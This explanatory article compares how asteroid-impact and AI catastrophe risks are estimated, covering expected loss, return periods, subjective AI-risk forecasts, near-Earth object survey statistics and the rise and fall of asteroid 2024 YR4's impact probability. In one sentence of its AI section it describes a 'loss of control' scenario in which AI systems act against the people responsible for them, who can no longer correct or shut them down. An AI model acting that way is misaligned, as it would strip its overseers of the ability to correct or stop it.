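# Estimating catastrophic risks from asteroids and AI, and deciding what to do about them

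## What a risk estimate is and what it is used for

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm human civilisation worldwide. Asteroid impact and artificial intelligence (AI) both appear on lists of such risks, and people estimate the probability of a catastrophe from each. Astronomers have tracked asteroids for decades and can calculate how often one of a given size should hit the Earth. There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so most estimates of AI risk come from the judgement of specialists, often collected in surveys. A government deciding how much to spend on either danger, or what to forbid, receives both kinds of estimate as percentages.

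Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), in a part that Congress added in 2022, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of threats include asteroid and comet impacts and the use and development of emerging technologies. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used the same definitions in an assessment by RAND, an American research organisation. Scholars often define these terms differently. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, takes global catastrophe to mean the collapse of modern civilisation. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone. In its broader sense, existential risk also includes any permanent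 loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

The probability of a catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* explains that it is always the probability that some event passes a minimum severity. It therefore equals the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance that, if it does, the harm passes that minimum. In an invented example, a war has a 1% chance of breaking out and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing civilisation to collapse, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. Defining catastrophe as extinction instead of collapse would give a lower probability for the same war.

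### How asteroids and AI could do harm

The damage an asteroid does depends heavily on its size, and also on its speed, angle, composition and where it comes down. Wheeler (2025), a NASA researcher, says in the talk *Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* that the blast wave is the main hazard at most sizes, usually ahead of heat from the fireball; a large ocean impact can also flood coasts. Below about 300 metres, researchers generally expect only local damage, which can mean none at all. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which an object of 200 metres or less lands somewhere remote and affects nobody, while one only slightly smaller, over a crowded region, has a small chance of affecting a million people. Much larger impacts could change the climate. Dust would cool the planet, debris falling back from the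 crater could start fires on several continents, and in the worst cases the dust would block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis. An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide is still the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction. Nobody can test a model of these global effects directly, so researchers rely on evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and the traces of old impacts.

AI catastrophe has no comparable scale of sizes, and people use the phrase for quite different scenarios. In misuse, someone uses a capable system to do deliberate harm that they could not have managed alone, such as a cyberattack or the release of an engineered pathogen. In an accident, a system that operators have trusted with something important, such as a power grid, fails in a way they did not foresee. In loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can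 no longer correct them or shut them down. Predictions of extinction usually involve loss of control. These categories are not settled. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organisation, reported on a meeting of members of Congress and security specialists under the headings of misuse, proliferation (the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people) and loss of control.

### Likelihood and severity together

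*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) defines the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity. This product is also called expected loss.

A 2025 exercise for asteroid specialists illustrates the arithmetic. The organisers invented an asteroid between 50 and 280 metres across with about a 1.6% chance of hitting the Earth, and NASA's risk model simulated millions of possible impacts. The middle column below shows Wheeler's results for the cases in which the asteroid hits, and the right-hand column shows those results multiplied by 1.6%.

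| People affected | Chance if the asteroid hits | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 0.8% |
| More than 1,000 | 43% | 0.7% |
| More than 10,000 | 26% | 0.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 10% | 0.16% |
| More than 1 million | 1% | 0.016% |

In the simulated impacts, the average number of people affected was about 50,000, where "affected" covers everything from broken windows to death. Multiplying by the 0.016 probability of impact gives an expected loss of 800 people. That figure is useful for comparing the asteroid with other uses of the same money, but it describes what would happen poorly, because nearly half of the simulated impacts affect nobody and one in ten affects more than 100,000 people. Nugent and colleagues similarly worry that an average across all asteroids hides the rare impacts with global effects, which matter most, because impacts with purely local effects are so much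 more common.

### Where a probability comes from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully forecast extinction from AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past observations, deduction from a model of the world, or the forecaster's own judgement.

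Car insurers estimate risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a set of cases called the reference class. The choice of class is never quite objective, but for car accidents it might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. This method is much less reliable for rare events. Suppose that an asteroid of some size strikes with a probability of 0.004 a year, an example that Beard and colleagues use, and that the record covers 100 years. There is then about a 67% chance that the record contains no strikes, and an analyst who trusted it would conclude that they never happen. Counting near misses helps, but nothing fully makes up for the missing data on the most extreme events, because no species has a record of its own extinction. The choice of data can also outweigh every other factor in an estimate. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a pandemic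 from laboratory research that used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Analysts can use a model to estimate the risk of events missing from the historical record. This works unusually well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency to large ones that nobody has seen. Engineers use a different kind of model, the fault tree. They work backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, then add or multiply the probabilities of those smaller failures. Either kind of estimate persuades only people who accept its assumptions, and it leaves out model error, the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can supply the probability of its own failure. Outside checks can still make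 failure less likely. For example, Nugent and colleagues observe that estimates of how often asteroids strike have stayed broadly similar over many decades while the catalogue of known objects grew, which suggests that undiscovered asteroids have much the same sorts of orbit as known ones.

When neither records nor models can supply an estimate, people have to rely on judgement. A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes something. Frequentists would hardly count this as a probability, because they hold that a probability has to rest on observed frequencies. In the Bayesian view, people start with a prior belief and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. The prior can decide the answer when there is little evidence, but it soon stops mattering when there is plenty. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including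 every one that dealt with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a subjective probability can justify very little, at least in public policy. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition. Beard and colleagues are more hopeful, since other sciences use expert opinion successfully and people who state a subjective probability can be asked for their reasons. They concede, however, that authors in this field seldom explain their reasons properly or say how uncertain they are. The two positions are closer than they look. A subjective probability is probably enough to justify research or a minor precaution. A burdensome rule that binds people who do not share the judgement has to be justified by the reasons behind it, and the number adds little to those reasons.

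### From return period to probability

For natural hazards, scientists often state a frequency as a return period, the average time between events of a given size. To turn it into the probability of at least one event in a given stretch of time, they use

P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

where t is the stretch of time and T the return period, both in years. TU Delft's *Return Period & Design Life*, a page of teaching material for engineers, derives it in a few lines. The expected number of events in t years is t/T. If the events are independent and rare, their number follows the Poisson distribution, which gives exp(−t/T) as the chance of no events at all. Subtracting that from 1 leaves the chance of one or more.

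An event with a return period of 100,000 years therefore has a chance of 1 − exp(−71/100,000), or about 0.07%, of occurring in a life of 71 years, the current world average. Dividing t by T gives practically the same answer when t is this short compared with T, but not over longer periods. For example, the US Geological Survey (USGS) considers ground shaking with a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years. The chance in 500 years is about 65% by the formula (63% on the USGS page), not 100%. An event also does not become "due" once its return period has passed. USGS notes elsewhere that a rare flood does not reduce the chance of another one soon afterwards.

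The formula also assumes a constant rate. That is reasonable for asteroids over a human lifetime, but very hard to defend for AI, because the systems change from month to month. A 5% chance of an AI disaster this century therefore doesn't imply any particular chance for next year.

### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Probabilities can express different kinds of uncertainty. One is randomness, which remains even when analysts understand a process well. They may know the long-run rate of impacts but not which century will bring the next one. Another is ignorance that more data would remove. A particular asteroid is either on course to hit the Earth or not, and its impact probability mostly reflects how well astronomers know its orbit. This is why the estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 changed so much as observations came in. Some ignorance could be removed in principle but is hard to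 remove in practice. Wheeler expects estimates of an asteroid's size and impact location to become more precise with time, but its exact structure and how it will break up may stay unknown until it arrives.

Deep uncertainty is a worse condition, in which analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. A wide range of outcomes does not by itself create deep uncertainty. The hypothetical asteroid of 2025 might have affected nobody or a million people, but one model could assign a probability to each outcome. With AI, people disagree about where the technology is heading before they get to probabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views on this and examines why they diverge. People who hold different views may also interpret new evidence differently, so more data may not resolve their disagreement.

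### What people do with an estimate

How good an estimate has to be depends on what it is used for. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), an earlier working paper by two of the same authors, distinguishes three uses. Prediction needs an accurate figure, setting priorities needs only a ranking, and coordination between groups often needs only a figure that everyone can provisionally accept.

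Ranking dangers is an undemanding use of risk estimates. A minister who wants to know which of two catastrophes is more likely doesn't need to know either probability precisely, as long as the uncertainty is smaller than the gap between them. But ranking by likelihood alone ignores severity. Ranking by worst outcome leaves out likelihood, and it cannot order extinction risks at all because their worst outcomes are equally bad.

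To choose a budget, a planner has to weigh costs against benefits. Rowe and Beard regard quantified probabilities as necessary for this, though often unrealistic for risks of this kind. Even with perfect probabilities, the planner would also need to know how much the spending would reduce each risk. Elga (2025) and co-authors describe a planner who divides $100 million among efforts against several disasters to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. If s is the chance of surviving one disaster with no spending, a the improvement from spending the whole budget on it, and v the share it actually receives, the planner maximises the product of (s + a × v) across the disasters. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of happening, which the full budget would cut to 9%, and another has a 2% chance, which it would cut to 0.5%. All the money should go to the less likely disaster. Overall survival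 is then 89.6%, compared with 89.2% if all the money goes to the more likely one. When the researchers gave people tasks of this type, participants' average allocations differed from the best ones.

An estimate used to trigger an action has to be precise only near the threshold for acting. If a government has promised to act on risks above 1%, an estimate of 0.001% to 0.1% is precise enough, even though its ends differ a hundredfold, because the whole range is below 1%. A range of 0.5% to 2% is narrower, but it leaves open whether the government has to act. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out that a measure that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Few measures have no downside at all, but many have downsides small enough that a rough estimate of the risk is enough to decide whether to take them.

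Informing the public requires the least precision and perhaps the most care. Nugent and colleagues tell readers that an asteroid of more than 140 metres is likelier to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given person. This gives a feel for the number, but it compares an event anywhere on the planet with one that happens to a single individual, so a hasty reader could conclude that asteroids kill more people than lightning does. Ranges can also be misread. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that puts the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%. Journalists and officials tend to reduce such a range to its middle or one of its ends, or to decide that experts know too little to be worth hearing. Rowe and Beard argue instead that an upper end of 7% is itself a reason to pay attention. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,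 whose practice Beard and colleagues recommend, reports likelihood and confidence on separate scales, which at least makes the two harder to confuse.

Problems also arise when people use an estimate for a purpose it was not made for. Rowe and Beard call a use "in context" when the estimate directly helps to assign resources against a risk, and "out of context" when it serves another purpose, such as raising awareness or justifying research. Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war because he thought more people would then take it seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern needed a probability of human extinction to set a discount rate, the rate at which a calculation marks down future benefits, and picked the highest he thought defensible. His figure became one of the most widely cited estimates of extinction risk, though he had not set out to measure that risk.

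## The long-run chance of an asteroid impact

Astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth mostly by counting near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to the Earth's. They allow for the objects they have missed, then calculate how often a population like that should collide with the Earth. The result is an average over many thousands of years, not the chance that a particular asteroid will hit on a known date.

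### From brightness to size

Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2023), in *NEOMOD 2*, based their estimate on the Catalina Sky Survey, whose main telescope in Arizona detected about 14,000 different near-Earth objects between 2013 and 2022. A telescope of this kind records how bright an object looks, which depends on its distance as well as its size. Astronomers therefore calculate its absolute magnitude, H, the brightness it would have at a standard distance from the Sun and the observer. The scale runs backwards, so brighter objects have lower values. They then assume an albedo, the share of sunlight that the surface reflects, and obtain the diameter D in kilometres from

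D = (1329 / √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

With the usual albedo of 0.14, an H of 17.75 corresponds to a diameter of 1 kilometre and an H of 22 to 140 metres. A dark asteroid with an H of 22 and an albedo of 0.05 would be nearly 240 metres across. Counts of "140-metre asteroids" are counts of objects brighter than H = 22, so they leave out some dark asteroids larger than 140 metres and include some pale ones that are smaller. Nugent and colleagues checked the model against a later version that includes diameters, and found no sign that counting by brightness distorts the impact rate.

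The recorded magnitudes also change as astronomers remeasure the asteroids. The international catalogue listed 898 objects brighter than H = 17.75 in August 2020 but only 805 in March 2023, even though astronomers had kept discovering such objects and had removed none. The count fell because nearly a hundred asteroids turned out to be fainter, and so presumably smaller, than astronomers had thought.

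### Correcting for objects not yet found

To allow for the missing objects, Nesvorný and colleagues calculated the chance that the survey would detect an asteroid with a given orbit and brightness. This depends on whether the telescope pointed at it, whether it was bright enough that night, and whether it moved so fast that its image smeared into a streak. To measure the effect of brightness, they listed the known asteroids that should have appeared in each night's images and counted how many the software detected.

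They then simulated asteroids drifting out of eleven regions of the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, with comets as a twelfth source. They multiplied the simulated population by the detection chances to predict what the survey should have seen, and adjusted the mix of sources and sizes until the prediction matched the real detections as closely as possible. The best-matching population is their estimate of the real one.

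In the same simulations, a large near-Earth object has a chance of roughly 0.0015 per million years of hitting the Earth. There are a little over 900 such objects, so one should hit about every 700,000 years. The full calculation gives 650,000. A smaller object is more likely to hit than a large one, because a larger share of the smaller objects come from a part of the asteroid belt that sends asteroids onto dangerous orbits.

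| Minimum diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 936 | 91% | 650,000 years |
| 140 m | 22,800 | 46% | 21,400 years |
| about 10 m | 12 million | 0.3% | 17 to 29 years |

The number and share in the middle row are Nugent and colleagues' averages of several estimates, and the other figures come from Nesvorný and colleagues. Harris and Chodas disagree with these figures. They look at how often surveys detect asteroids already in the catalogue. If nearly every detection is a repeat, few objects can be left to find. They estimate that about 96% of 1-kilometre objects have been found. For 140-metre objects, they calculate an average interval of 37,000 years between impacts.

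### Checking against airbursts and craters

Objects about 10 metres across hit the Earth often enough that people have observed them exploding in the atmosphere. Satellite records suggest one impact about every 10 years, to within a factor of two. Nesvorný and colleagues' basic model gave an interval of 29 years. But the survey had detected more small objects on Earth-like orbits than the model could explain, and they suggested that the Earth's gravity tears some larger asteroids apart as they pass. When they roughly allowed for this, the interval fell to 17 years.

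Estimates of the impact rate still differ widely. Deam, Devillepoix and colleagues (2025), in *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors*, report that published estimates for 10-metre objects range from one every 2 to 3 years to one every 20 to 40. A 300-year simulation in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. I* (2026) produced five such impacts, or about ten if objects on comet-like orbits are included, though their contribution is very uncertain. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) includes an observed rate of about one impact every two years for objects of at least 7.5 metres, based on 14 recorded impacts. That is several times the simulated rate, even allowing for the smaller minimum size.

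Objects this small are mostly harmless, so the disagreement matters less. For larger ones, the best check is the Moon, where craters survive for billions of years. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) found that telescope counts of objects above 100 metres agreed well with the craters on the lunar plains, which record the average impact rate over 3 billion years. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) adds that the rate has generally varied by little more than a factor of two in that time, which is good support for treating impacts as random events with a constant frequency. Chapman thought the numbers were least secure between about 10 and 200 metres, a range that includes the 140-metre objects that now concern governments. Asteroids of these sizes are too rare for anyone to see them explode and too faint to find easily.

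### Five million simulated orbits

Nugent and colleagues made a separate estimate for objects 140 metres or larger, as a semester project for six undergraduates. The students generated 5 million simulated objects with NEOMOD2, a model by Nesvorný and colleagues. They then used Horizons, a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory service that calculates the paths of bodies in the solar system, to find each object's close approaches to the Earth over 150 years. Three of the 5 million hit the Earth.

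Three impacts among 5 million objects in 150 years give a chance of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per object per year. Astronomers had found 10,502 real objects of this size by mid-2023, which the team took to be 46% of the total, so there should be about 22,800. Multiplying that total by the chance per object gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year, or one every 11,000 years. Over a lifetime of 71 years, the chance of an impact is about 0.65%.

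Nugent and colleagues' estimate is based on only three impacts, so it is very uncertain. They give a range of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which corresponds to one impact fewer or one more. A standard 95% interval for a count of three is much wider, from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Nesvorný and colleagues used the same population model with better statistics and found a rate only about half as high. If their rate is right, the expected number of impacts was one or two, and the chance of seeing three or more was about one in five. The two results are therefore compatible, and the lower one is probably the better estimate. It implies a lifetime chance of about 0.33%. Nugent and colleagues list seven rates for this size, going back to 1958. Five are between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ a year, though the highest of the seven is some 50 times the lowest.

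They then compared their result with dangers that people know better. The table below converts some of their data into chances over 71 years.

| Event | Chance in 71 years | Chance of death if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Injury-causing car crash (Massachusetts) | 26% | 1.2% |
| Treatment for possible rabies after a bite (US) | 15% | 0.0006% |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning (Denmark) | 1.5% | 9% |
| Asteroid of 140 m or more hits the Earth | 0.65% | no single figure |
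| Lightning strike (US) | 0.006% | 10% |

The asteroid row describes an event anywhere on the planet, while every other row describes something that happens to a particular person. Nugent and colleagues do not give one overall probability of dying in an impact, because they object to averaging harmless impacts with catastrophic ones.

### The chance of being killed by an asteroid

Earlier researchers did calculate that average. In *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, Boslough (2019) considers a 1994 *Nature* article by Clark Chapman and David Morrison the first comprehensive risk assessment for asteroids and comets. The chapter they drafted in 1993 with the psychologist Paul Slovic gives much the same reasoning.

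The estimate for smaller impacts scales up from Tunguska, the 1908 explosion that flattened a Siberian forest. The area of destruction in hectares, taken as 10,000 × Y^(2/3), where Y is the energy in megatons of TNT, is multiplied by the average population density. A repeat of Tunguska would kill about 14,000 people on average, though most such explosions would kill nobody. Over the long run, these explosions would kill tens of people a year. An impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, which meant about 5 billion people when the estimate was made, but would happen only once in 100 million years, for an average of 50 deaths a year.

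Most of the risk came from impacts of intermediate size. Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, chiefly through famine. Dust in the stratosphere would cool the surface by a few degrees for months, causing harvests to fail, and few countries store enough food for a year. They thought an asteroid a little over 1.5 kilometres across might be enough to cause such a catastrophe, and expected one that large every 500,000 years. If each impact killed 1.5 billion people, the average would be 3,000 deaths a year. Including deaths from large tsunamis, they put a person's lifetime chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

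The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* gives a different figure, 1 in 40,000, in a table credited to the *Nature* article. The accompanying text reaches the same number by assuming a catastrophe every million years instead of every 500,000, which may explain the difference. The table also puts the risk of dying in a plane crash at 1 in 20,000. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue*, a newspaper report on the original article, described the two risks as equal, which fits the figure in the 1993 chapter better than the one in the table.

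### Where global catastrophe begins

The calculation depends heavily on how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe, which nobody knows. Morrison and colleagues put the threshold between just under 1 kilometre and just under 4, and this uncertainty alone produces the twentyfold range in their estimate of lifetime risk. The Planetary Society's range is 0.5 to 5 kilometres. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives 3 kilometres as the best estimate, but quotes an average toll of 91 deaths a year from a model based on a much smaller threshold.

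Boslough doubts that there is a definite size. The same asteroid might start enough fires to darken the sky if it hit one place, but have little global effect if it fell into a deep ocean. Models do not establish a definite size either. NASA researcher Mathias (2019) told a conference that the standard model of global effects rested entirely on assumptions and was not tied to specific physics, although those effects were the largest hazard in assessments covering all sizes of asteroid.

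The direct harm from an impact is easier to estimate than its effects on society. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2015), in *On the Influence of Impact Effect Modelling*, divided the world map into cells and multiplied the chance of an impact in each by the number of people exposed and their vulnerability to effects such as blast and heat. No similar calculation exists for how societies would respond to global food shortages. After a year without harvests, governments and trade might collapse, or countries might ration food and recover.

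Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, surveyed the research and found that it concentrated on the physical and environmental effects of impacts. Baum considers the threshold for global catastrophe deeply uncertain and possibly non-existent. The paper therefore proposes a "policy boundary", a limit placed on the cautious side of a danger whose exact position is unknown, and sets it at 100 metres for global environmental effects. This is extremely cautious, since a 3-kilometre asteroid has 27,000 times the mass of a 100-metre one, and researchers generally expect only local damage from asteroids smaller than about 300 metres. The boundary is a sensible reason to look for smaller asteroids, which is harmless and relatively inexpensive, but a weak reason to do anything expensive or dangerous.

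Baum also considers a risk that most studies leave out, that a country might mistake an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Baum mentions one such explosion near the US air base at Thule in Greenland, and notes that many other things have set off false alarms of nuclear war. Morrison and colleagues knew of no public record that asteroid explosions had raised tension during the Cold War, and pointed out that surveillance satellites could recognise these explosions. They worried more about newer nuclear powers without such satellites. Baum puts the minimum asteroid size for this danger at only 1 metre. Telescopes can find only a tiny fraction of objects that small before they arrive, so any remedy has to come from better warning systems and from governments sharing satellite data.

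### How finding asteroids lowers the risk

By 2019, Boslough put the average toll from impacts at about 100 deaths a year, down from an estimate of 3,000 in the early 1990s. The estimate fell even though nobody had deflected an asteroid. Better models probably explain some of the drop, but Boslough attributes a large part of it to the surveys.

Astronomers have to treat an undiscovered asteroid as a random member of the population. Once they know its orbit, they can usually rule out an impact for about the next century and remove it from the calculation. Suppose there are 1,000 large asteroids, each with a 1.5 in a billion chance of hitting in any year. The chance of an impact within a century is then about 0.015%. If astronomers find 900 of them and rule out an impact from each, only the other 100 still count, and the estimate falls to 0.0015%. If one of the 900 had been on course to hit,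 the estimate would have risen to nearly 100%, but there would have been time to do something about it.

Astronomers have found a little under half of the objects that are 140 metres or larger, and Nugent and colleagues say that none of those found has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Excluding them from Nesvorný and colleagues' rate leaves a roughly 0.18% chance of an impact over 71 years. This reduction applies only as far ahead as the orbits are predictable, so the expected number of impacts over a million years does not change.

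The lower toll also changes the comparison with lightning. A hundred deaths a year among nearly 8 billion people is a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million. Lightning kills about 1 in 160,000 Americans, according to Nugent and colleagues, so an individual is more likely to be killed by lightning. Unlike the toll from lightning, the asteroid average comes almost entirely from disasters that have not happened in recorded history. Boslough notes that there is still no confirmed case of an asteroid killing anyone.

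Surveys are much less useful against long-period comets, which spend most of their time in the outer solar system. Astronomers might discover one only a few months before it reached the Earth. In 2004, Chapman estimated that comets made up about 1% of the total risk, but their share grows as astronomers rule out impacts by more asteroids. Morrison and colleagues put the chance of human extinction from a large comet at less than 1 in 100 million a year.

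### The American survey goals

Chapman and Morrison's analysis led to a recommendation to find the largest asteroids first, because they carried most of the risk, numbered only about a thousand, and were the easiest to see. At the end of 1992 astronomers had found fewer than 10% of those over 1 kilometre. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% within a decade. By early 2004 astronomers had found about 55%, and Deam and colleagues now estimate that 90 to 95% have been found.

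Nesvorný and colleagues estimated that between 44 and 123 large asteroids were still undiscovered in late 2022, and that at the recent pace it could take more than a decade to find 99% of all large asteroids. When they simulated the survey's past observations, about 4% of the simulated large asteroids never appeared in an image. Some had orbits that kept them out of view for long periods, and others came close only in the southern sky, which a telescope in Arizona covers poorly. Newer telescopes in Chile and South Africa should find many of these.

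Chapman expected that once NASA reached its first goal, nearly half of the remaining risk would come from asteroids between 70 and 600 metres across. Congress set a goal for much of this range in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90% of objects of 140 metres or more by 2020. NASA missed that deadline. By January 2025, astronomers had found 11,186 of these objects, about half of the estimated total. The count had risen by fewer than 700 since mid-2023, and at that rate reaching 90% would take about two more decades.

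Deam and colleagues expect two new facilities, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor mission, to speed up the search. NEO Surveyor is an infrared space telescope designed to detect the heat that asteroids give off. This should help it find dark asteroids, which reflect little sunlight, and make size estimates depend less on a guess about albedo. It can also search closer to the Sun's direction than telescopes on the ground can. The 19-metre asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring many people, approached undetected from that direction.

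## The impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4

The impact rates above describe asteroids in general. Once astronomers have observed a particular asteroid for long enough to estimate its orbit, they can calculate its impact probability, the chance that it will hit the Earth on a given date. These probabilities are nearly always tiny, and most soon fall to zero. Asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, briefly had a much higher one. On 18 February 2025 NASA put its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Six days later NASA had lowered its estimate to 0.004%.

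### From discovery to the all-clear

A survey telescope in Chile detected the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. It was already moving away and fading. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reviewed the episode for NASA after interviewing 36 specialists. Three groups monitor asteroids for possible impacts: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS, a service in Italy. All three soon calculated that 2024 YR4 had about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032.

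Further observations usually rule out a possible impact quickly, but the probability for 2024 YR4 rose for more than seven weeks. The table gives NASA's estimates, as reported by Borzych and in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | – |
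| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | – |
| 27 January | 1.2% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| 3 June | negligible | 4.3% |

The impact probability peaked just after a gap in the data. Moonlight had stopped observations for about a week, and afterwards the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed some of the world's largest telescopes to observe it. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, attribute the fall in the probability to those telescopes. ESA's estimate had peaked at 2.8%, and measurements from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it in a day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies, ended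 the alert on 24 February with its *Final Notification* (2025).

The closest precedent is Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across. In late 2004 astronomers gave it a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Within days they found it in archived images from three months before its discovery, and the longer record ruled out the impact. Astronomers also searched archived images for 2024 YR4, which had come within reach of telescopes in 2016. One set from that year covered the part of the sky where the asteroid would have been if it were on course to hit the Earth. Nobody found it there, but Micheli and colleagues explain that it would have been barely bright enough to show up, so its absence did not rule out an impact.

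### The chance of hitting the Moon

After astronomers ruled out an impact with the Earth, the asteroid's possible positions still included the Moon's. The chance of a lunar impact therefore kept rising after the alert ended, and reached 4.3% when the James Webb Space Telescope made its last measurement of the year in May 2025. A lunar impact would not have harmed anyone on the ground, but Micheli and colleagues note that debris from it might have threatened spacecraft around the Earth.

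Astronomers widely assumed that they would have to wait until 2028 to see the asteroid again. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes how a team found two short periods in February 2026 when Webb might detect it against stars whose positions are known very precisely. Webb detected it on 18 and 26 February, and NASA (2026) counts these observations among the faintest ever made of an asteroid. They showed that 2024 YR4 will pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface, which rules out the lunar impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) also excludes any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years, including a remote possibility in 2047.

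### Calculating the probability

A telescope image gives an asteroid's direction at one moment, but not its distance or speed. Astronomers measure that direction against the background stars on many nights, and each measurement has a small error. They calculate the orbit that best fits the measurements, giving more weight to the precise ones. Many slightly different orbits fit nearly as well. A computer generates a large sample of these, in which better-fitting orbits appear more often. It then follows each one forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets to the date of the encounter. The share that hits the Earth is the impact probability.

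*The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* plots 300 sample orbits from 27 January 2025, when NASA's estimate was 1.2%. On average, three or four orbits in a sample of that size would hit the Earth. Counting hits becomes slow when the probability is very low. At 0.004%, a computer would have to follow 25,000 orbits to get one hit on average. NASA's monitoring system uses a method that gives accurate results with less computing.

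The asteroid's possible positions in 2032 formed a long, narrow strip. Small errors in an asteroid's estimated speed build up with every trip around the Sun, so astronomers can predict its path much better than its position along that path. When the strip crosses the Earth, an impact is possible.

Suppose the strip is 100 Earth-widths long, every position on it is equally likely, and the Earth lies somewhere on it. The chance of an impact is then 1 in 100, or 1%. If new observations rule out half of the strip and the Earth is on the half that remains, the chance rises to 1 in 50, or 2%. Another halving, to 25 Earth-widths, raises it to 4% if the Earth is still on the strip. The next observations shrink the strip to about 12 Earth-widths, and the Earth is now outside it. The probability drops from 4% to zero, although the asteroid has been on the same course all along.

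### Why it rose before it fell

None of the earlier figures in this example was a mistake. If 100 asteroids all start with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, then after the first halving about 50 have dropped to zero and the rest have risen to 2%. After the second, about 25 are left at 4% each, and on average one of them hits. The average probability across all 100 is 1% at every stage.

Observations often trim the strip a little at a time. If they remove a tenth of it, a 1% impact probability has a 90% chance of rising to 1.1% and a 10% chance of falling to zero. Small rises are therefore common and falls are steep, a pattern ESA calls well understood. Because the possible rise and fall balance out, the increase from 1.2% to 2.3% and then to 3.1% was no reason to expect the next figure to be higher on average.

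In a real strip, positions near the best estimate are more likely than those near the ends. Suppose the best estimate stays 20 Earth-widths away from the Earth while its standard error, roughly the typical gap between estimate and truth, shrinks from 80 Earth-widths to 40, 20, 10 and 5. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the impact probability goes from 0.5% to 0.9%, 1.2%, 0.5% and 0.003%. It is highest when the standard error equals the distance between the best estimate and the Earth. It then falls because the Earth is further out on the tail of the curve.

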